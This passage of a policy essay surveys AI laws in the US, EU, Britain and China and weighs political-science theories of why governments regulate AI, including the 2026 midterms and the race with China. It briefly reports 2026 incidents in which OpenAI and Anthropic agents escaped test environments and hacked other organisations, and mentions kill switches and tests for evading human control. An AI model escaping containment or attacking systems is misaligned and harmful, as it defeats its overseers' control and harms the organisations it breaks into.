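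New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047 and would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's enacted law. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office will oversee them, and fines for repeat violations will go up to $3 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

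California has also acted on a more familiar danger, harm from companion chatbots. Since January 2026, SB 243 has required companies that run them to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Families can sue if a violation injures someone, whereas under SB 53 only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties.

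On jobs, the states have mostly collected information. New York added a box to the form that companies file before mass layoffs, which they can tick if automation was a cause, but ticking it does not prevent the layoffs.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since February 2025, it has banned a short list of uses, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people into harming themselves. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

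Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so some models are covered by the EU's strictest rules but not by California's. An official code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists four systemic risks that every such developer must consider: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. No other binding law in force in the places described here deals with loss of control so directly.

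The EU has kept to its original timetable for frontier models but postponed the rules that most directly affect daily life. The act treats AI as high-risk when, for example, employers use it to sort job applications, banks use it to judge borrowers, or police use it to assess evidence. Companies selling such systems were supposed to meet tests of accuracy and human oversight from August 2026. They now have until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices.

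Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those frontier rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales, or €600 million for a company that sells €20 billion a year. The first test concerns incidents that summer in which agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In October the Commission used its new powers to ask both companies for information. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. By early December it had not fined anyone over the break-outs.

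It may not get much further, because the act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-outs could still count as a failure of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the act applies that broadly. If the exemption holds, the EU can regulate what companies sell but has much less control over what happens in their laboratories, where the newest models run before their safeguards are finished.

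European regulators have acted quickly when an older law was clear. In the spring of 2023, Italy's privacy regulator used data protection rules to make OpenAI suspend ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Like the American export ban, this action applied a law written for other purposes to an AI product.

### Britain

Britain has done more than most countries to study catastrophic risk from AI but has passed no law about it. In November 2023 it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to cooperate on research but took on no legal duty.

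The lasting result was the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking, and for signs that a model could evade human control. Developers give it access voluntarily. It can tell them what it finds, but it has no power to require access or stop a release.

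The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". By early 2026 ministers had not put a bill before Parliament.

Parliament has legislated on harms that already have victims. The Online Safety Act of 2023 covers illegal content and the protection of children on many online services, including some chatbots. Creating a sexual image of an adult without their consent, with or without AI, has also been a crime in England and Wales since February 2026.

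### China

China was the first to have binding rules for chatbots. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services open to the public in China. Providers must use lawful training data, protect users' personal information and keep out banned content, which includes anything that threatens the state or departs from "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and register with the authorities.

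This process works much like a licence. A 2024 technical standard requires developers to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. Most of the risks the standard lists concern a model's output, such as incitement, discrimination or false information.

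Since September 2025, China has required providers to put a visible label on AI-made text, images, sound and video that could mislead people, and a hidden label in the file. In China, the fake that fooled Denise would have carried a visible label if its maker had obeyed the law. In December 2025, China's internet regulator also drafted rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, which would require a person to take over the conversation when a user threatens suicide.

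China's measures on generative AI address concerns about false information and privacy, as well as the government's own concern about dissent. They do not apply to research or to models that a company keeps in-house, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during an internal test. The lawyers see the same gap in the European act. Chinese officials have discussed loss of control in a national framework on AI safety, but that framework is non-binding guidance.

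### After Bletchley

The later summits focused less on safety. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would refuse to develop or release a model. This was the most specific promise from any of the summits, and California's SB 53 later required something similar. In February 2025 France called its meeting an "action" summit and gave more time to investment. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. India's "impact" summit in February 2026 emphasized spreading AI's benefits to poorer countries. More governments signed its declaration than any earlier one, but like the others it imposed no legal duties.

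In August 2025, the United Nations set up a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss rules, and the expert panel that later examined the break-in at Hugging Face. The General Assembly limited both to civilian uses of AI, so neither covers weapons, and it asked the panel to inform policy without prescribing it. Neither body can inspect a company or give orders to a government. Amodei's proposal for talks with China would need a more powerful forum or a direct agreement between the two countries.

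### Binding measures by jurisdiction

The table lists laws written at least partly with AI in mind. It leaves out the voluntary arrangements and the export controls that the United States used in June 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Binding measure | Danger covered | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes | May 2025; removal duty from May 2026 |
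| California | SB 53 | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | January 2026 |
| California | SB 243 | Suicide and harm to children linked to companion chatbots | January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm from frontier models | January 2027 |
| European Union | AI Act, banned uses | Manipulation, social scoring | February 2025 |
| European Union | AI Act, general-purpose models | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
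| European Union | AI Act, high-risk uses | Unfair or faulty decisions in hiring, credit and policing | December 2027 |
| Britain (England and Wales) | Offence of creating intimate images without consent | Sexual deepfakes | February 2026 |
| China | Interim measures on generative AI | Banned content, false information, misuse of personal data | August 2023 |
| China | Labelling measures | AI-made content passing as real | September 2025 |

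## What moves governments on AI

In December 2025, 60% of American voters wanted more regulation of AI. That month President Trump ordered his officials to attack the state laws that provided most of the country's existing AI regulation. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* said the order "challenges the will of voters" in states run by both parties. Majority support evidently isn't enough to make a government regulate AI. Political scientists would explain this by how much voters care about the issue, what organised interests want, or rivalry between countries. These explanations differ on when governments would act, so the dates of the measures offer a rough test of them.

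### Public demand

Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared voters to the thermostat in a house. A thermostat signals only that the room is too cold or too warm, and voters likewise tell pollsters only that they want more of a policy or less. In symbols,

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy the public prefers, P is the amount it has, and R is its demand for more. Suppose that voters want AI regulation at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the government supplies 20. Demand is then 40. If Congress raises the supply to 45, demand falls to 15, although nobody has changed their mind.

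Wlezien found that when the US Congress appropriated more for defence and five social programmes between 1977 and 1991, public support for further increases fell. In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien extended the work to 19 areas of spending in the United States, Britain and Canada, and found that governments also respond to what the public wants. How closely they respond depends partly on the issue's salience, since a politician wins few votes by providing something that voters want but never think about.

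This is the strongest version of the opinion account. It explains why Congress did so little about AI when most people were worried about it but only 7% of voters put it among their top five priorities. It also explains why members wrote so many bills once that share had tripled.

Support for more regulation had grown from 60% to 66% by October 2026, according to Navigator Research. If each sample was about 1,000 people, the rise is nearly three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In Wlezien's equation, demand can rise because people want more policy or because they have less of it. On paper, people had slightly more regulation than before, because California's law on frontier models took effect in January and the federal government forced two models off the market in June. If voters noticed these changes, the level of regulation they wanted must have risen by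 more than the actual level did.

But they may not have noticed. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Soroka and Wlezien say that people learn which way policy is moving from television and newspapers. In the weeks before the October poll, the news was that Trump had called the danger a hoax and refused a slowdown. Someone who heard only that could reasonably have concluded that the government was doing less.

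Wlezien's work on defence suggests that perceived threats are another cause. He expected Americans to prefer higher defence spending when the Soviet Union seemed more threatening, which he measured by how many people disliked Russia. AI agents that break into companies could similarly raise the level of AI regulation people prefer. Existing rules can also become inadequate even if no one repeals them, because rules that suit a chatbot may cover little of what an agent can do.

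The rise could also be due to who is president. In *Beyond the Thermostat*, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (2018) argue that most people don't follow policy at all. They know which party holds the White House and infer the rest. In the simplest model, a third of voters are to the left of both parties, a third are to the right of both, and a third are in between. The middle third wants the government to do less under a Democrat and more under a Republican, so support for "more" rises from 33% to 67% when a Republican replaces a Democrat, even if nobody's views change. If this is right, demand for AI regulation would grow under Trump almost whatever he did.

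Coggins and colleagues limit this to issues on which the parties regularly take opposite sides, however, and AI wasn't one in 2026. About half of Americans agreed with neither party's AI policies, and majorities of Democrats (74%), independents (56%) and Republicans (61%) wanted more regulation. When an issue doesn't regularly divide the parties, Coggins and colleagues expect events to change opinion and the change to last. A breakdown by party would help explain the six-point rise. The president's party is the likelier cause if the rise came almost entirely from Democrats, while the break-ins are the likelier cause if Republicans moved as much.

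The model is also harder to apply to AI than to budgets. Wlezien chose spending because Congress sets a figure every year and pollsters had asked about it every year. AI regulation has no such figure, and the federal government is loosening some rules while California tightens others, so even an attentive voter might struggle to say which way policy is moving.

### Business and quiet politics

Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers care intensely about these rules because they can lose their jobs in a takeover, but hardly any voters have heard of them. He found that organised managers generally got the rules they wanted, because they lobbied well and knew more than the legislators, who deferred to them. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* quotes his summary: "business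 power goes down as political salience goes up". His example of noisy politics was executive pay, which makes voters angry.

AI policy from 2023 to 2025 looks a lot like takeover law. The subject is technical, most of the experts work for AI companies, and industry supplied most of the witnesses at the Senate hearings that Leach studied. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, and the governor vetoed it. The laws that California and New York later enacted were milder. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies asked the EU to pause parts of its AI Act, and the EU later postponed the rules on high-risk uses. The rules on hiring software were delayed by 16 months, which a voter like Denise, the invented office manager, would be very unlikely to notice.

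Business doesn't always win when voters pay little attention to an issue. Much of the AI industry wanted a ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025, when few voters ranked AI as a priority. The industry lost to other organised interests, including 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and child-safety campaigners. So the best-organised side tends to win when voters aren't watching, and that side is usually business. In *Electorates, Interest-groups and the political economy of the health sector*, Benoit also disputes the neat division between quiet issues that interest groups decide and noisy ones that voters decide.

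AI developers spend modest sums on lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported about $24 million, but that covered all its federal lobbying, including on privacy and tax. The figures leave out lobbying in the states and the advice that officials ask companies for, which on Culpepper's theory gives companies more influence than lobbying does.

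### Whether ordinary voters have any influence

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made a broader claim about organised interests in a 2014 study of 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in American policy. They checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. They also estimated its support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th percentile of income, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

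On its own, support among middle-income people predicted policy adoption fairly well. But when Gilens and Page added support among affluent people and interest groups to the equation, the middle-income coefficient fell to 0.03, effectively zero, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Newspapers reported the study as finding that the United States was an oligarchy.

Critics pointed out that middle-income and affluent voters usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence statistically. Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in the same data that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page replied that counting majorities discards information about how far apart the groups were. Even if they are right,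 the critics' figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that middle-income voters have no influence at all.

In the five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed, people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects, and optimists were concentrated among the better off. But the most relevant finding by Gilens and Page, which their critics haven't much disputed, is that even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the US government made it only about 43% of the time. American law is hard to change, so three years of majority support without a federal law on frontier AI would be fairly ordinary even if no company had lobbied against one.

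### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

The AI industry also went beyond lobbying and campaigned publicly through super PACs, which are American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026, and AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

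| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife | Anthropic and its chief executive, among others |
| Aim | Light regulation, with national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| New York's 12th District primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

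Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost although his side outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one. Leading the Future may have helped to defeat him, but it didn't get a friendlier congressman. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

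AI groups grew cautious after the primaries. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In one of the few exceptions, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

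Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's groups did poorly while the safety groups "won big". That describes the results fairly, but they are weak evidence about how AI affected the vote. Democrats won nearly everywhere, and Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. A group that supported Democrats in close races would have done well even if its advertisements hadn't mentioned AI.

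Win rates also mislead because they include races that the backed candidate was already favoured to win, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that Leading the Future was modelled on, advertised that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, but crypto supplied about two-thirds of that money.

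Few people based their vote on AI, but campaign staff behaved as if it mattered more. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, cite one poll in which under 0.5% of voters said AI or data centres would be the issue that decided their vote, and another in which 3% called AI the country's most important problem. Yet the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its public guidance for almost half of the key battleground races, and technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising spending. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the party's victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest that AI influenced voters through other issues, such as the economy and corruption, which would explain why campaigns advertised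 on AI even though few voters named it in polls.

Ballot measures are better evidence, because voters decide on a question with no party's name beside it. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs has warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Public opinion clearly changed policy here, but on an issue that people could see around them. It is less clear how much this applies to rules for frontier models.

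The elections may matter most because they changed what politicians believe. A member of Congress who thought Leading the Future could end her career had a reason to stay quiet about AI, and that reason is weaker after November. The group reported no new donations for the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. The group even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of a bill for an AI kill switch. Leicht argued in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that public backlash and fear of industry money would peak at different times, and that the best chance to pass a law would come between the midterms and the next primaries.

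None of this refutes Culpepper's view that campaign donations were never the main source of business power. If he is right, companies that lost in November can still get the policies they want in 2027, when congressional staff ask them what counts as a frontier model.

### The race with China

According to Garekar, Trump told reporters in September 2026, "We're leading China in AI, and frankly I want to keep it that way." Trump also denies that AI could take over, but an official who accepted every warning about AI could still refuse to slow down in order to stay ahead of China.

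Suppose an official puts the chance of an AI disaster at 20% if the United States and China both race, 15% if only one does, and 5% if neither does. He would also accept an extra 8 percentage points of risk to get a lead or to avoid falling behind. The table combines these two considerations into one number, which he wants to be as low as possible.

| | China races | China slows down |
|---|---|---|
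| United States races | 20 | 15 − 8 = 7 |
| United States slows down | 15 + 8 = 23 | 5 |

If China races, he prefers to race too, because 20 is better than 23. If China slows down, he prefers to slow down, because 5 is better than 7. So he will refuse to slow down alone, but he would gladly sign an agreement if he could check that China was keeping it. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

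The result depends on how much he values the lead. If it were worth more than 10 points to him, he would race whatever China did. The situation would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and he would cheat on any agreement that didn't punish cheating. If the lead were worth less than 5, he would slow down even if China didn't. A leader who believes "whoever wins AI, wins" values the lead very highly.

The official's choice also depends on where the danger comes from. The table treats the two countries alike, but American companies have the most capable models. If China racing alone carried a risk of only 10%, because its developers are further from dangerous systems, the official should slow down alone unless the lead was worth more than 10 points. A lead is also worth having only if the leader can control what it builds. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a web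 page that accompanies Nate Soares's book on AI extinction, argues that nobody can win a race to superintelligence while the technical problems remain unsolved.

Rivalry and security best explain the American measures of June 2026. The National Security Agency led the work on the voluntary framework, and the Commerce Department relied on export controls. A government concerned mainly with jobs or children would have used other agencies and laws.

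Rivalry with China explains other decisions poorly. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China, in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government that put beating China above everything else would be unlikely to allow these sales. Defenders say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but Nvidia's interest in selling chips is a simpler explanation.

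Trump's refusal to slow down is also some evidence that public opinion is not the main influence on him. He refused seven weeks before an election, when 60% of voters thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). Two weeks later he had six companies sign a safety accord that contained no slowdown, as a president might if he wanted to reassure voters without giving up any of the lead.

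### Officials who doubt the danger or look away from it

The page that accompanies Soares's book describes officials and companies as each waiting for the other to act. Policymakers in Washington often assume the companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry say regulation will fix the problem. The head of Google, for instance, called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe.

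If this picture is accurate, it describes what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, which explains why a crowd can watch someone collapse without anyone calling an ambulance. This isn't quite avoidance, which would require officials to turn down information, and the record on that is mixed. Senators held hearings, Britain set up an institute to test models, and many British parliamentarians listened to the campaign group ControlAI. But Trump cancelled the rule that made companies report their largest training runs, so his officials learned less about them. He also wanted to cut regulation, so the cancellation doesn't show that he was avoiding the information.

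Many officials didn't believe what they heard. An adviser quoted on the same page said that in June 2025 Congress generally doubted the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence. That was defensible at the time, because companies often exaggerate. The break-ins in the summer of 2026 gave doubters a reason to reconsider, and some did. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for much of technology policy, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

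Governments can make a serious case for moving slowly. In 1980 David Collingridge observed that when a technology is new, governments can control it easily but don't know what to control, and by the time they know, it has become hard to change. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the same problem an evidence dilemma. A law passed early may aim at the wrong thing, delay useful medicines and be hard to repeal. The first draft of the EU's AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI by its intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models, so negotiators had to add them after ChatGPT appeared. Supporters of early action can reply that negotiators could add them quickly only because a draft law already existed.

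Caution of this kind justifies cheap steps that a government can reverse, such as testing models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. It doesn't justify waiting for proof if the proof might be a catastrophe. At least in principle, we can tell a cautious official from an evasive one because the cautious official can say in advance what evidence would persuade him to act, and acts when it arrives instead of finding fault with it.

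### Which came first

If public attention causes governments to act, it should come before the action. The table lists some of the main decisions alongside the share of American voters who put AI among their five priorities.

| Date | Decision | AI as a priority in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | Not measured, and ChatGPT does not exist |
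| December 2025 | Trump's order against state AI laws | 7% |
| June 2026 | Executive order on testing; export controls on two models | Between 7% and 11% |
| July 2026 | Original FRONTIER Act | Between 7% and 11% |
| September–October 2026 | White House accord and task force; many new proposals in Congress | 16% to 21% |
| November–December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act and two other strong proposals | No later figure |

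The June measures came before the steep rise in public attention, which is evidence that attention didn't cause them. Public opinion could still have played a part, because most voters were already worried and politicians can anticipate what voters will care about. But an administration trying to please voters would probably have announced the rules and taken credit for them, and this one kept them secret.

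The European case is clearer because the Commission drafted its AI law at least 19 months before anyone could use ChatGPT, so worry about chatbots can't have prompted it. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation in 2019, when she was seeking the Commission's presidency, and European officials had recently written strict rules on data protection. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the act's rules for the most capable models, which the European Parliament added to its version in June 2023, when ChatGPT was widely in the news. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. They failed, so neither business interests nor international rivalry decided the outcome in that instance.

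The order of events in Congress suggests that public opinion influenced legislators, but this evidence is weaker than it first appears. Hashim and Irwin described a "plethora" of ideas in the few weeks before 9 October, after AI's share had begun to climb steeply. However, the original FRONTIER Act came in July. The later proposals also followed the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere, as well as the September warnings from the heads of the companies, and those events could have influenced legislators directly, as well as influencing voters.

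The bills' contents offer a little evidence about whether legislators are following the public. The strongest proposals deal with dangerous models, which mainly concern researchers, safety campaigners and some of the companies. If legislators were simply following the public, those proposals would deal with electricity bills, layoffs and children's chatbots. Public attention may therefore have persuaded members to act on AI, while better-informed people decided which problems they would address. The FRONTIER Act also fits this explanation, because it stopped overriding stronger state laws after the midterms, against the wishes of much of the industry. That November, California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

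A federal law would better test both theories. If the thermostat model is right, demand for more regulation should fall after the law passes, and politicians may wrongly conclude that voters have turned against the law. If Culpepper is right, the companies will recover their influence once the subject gets less news coverage and officials start writing definitions and exemptions.

An AI bill would first have to pass Congress. Hashim estimated the morning after the election that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. With those majorities, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him.
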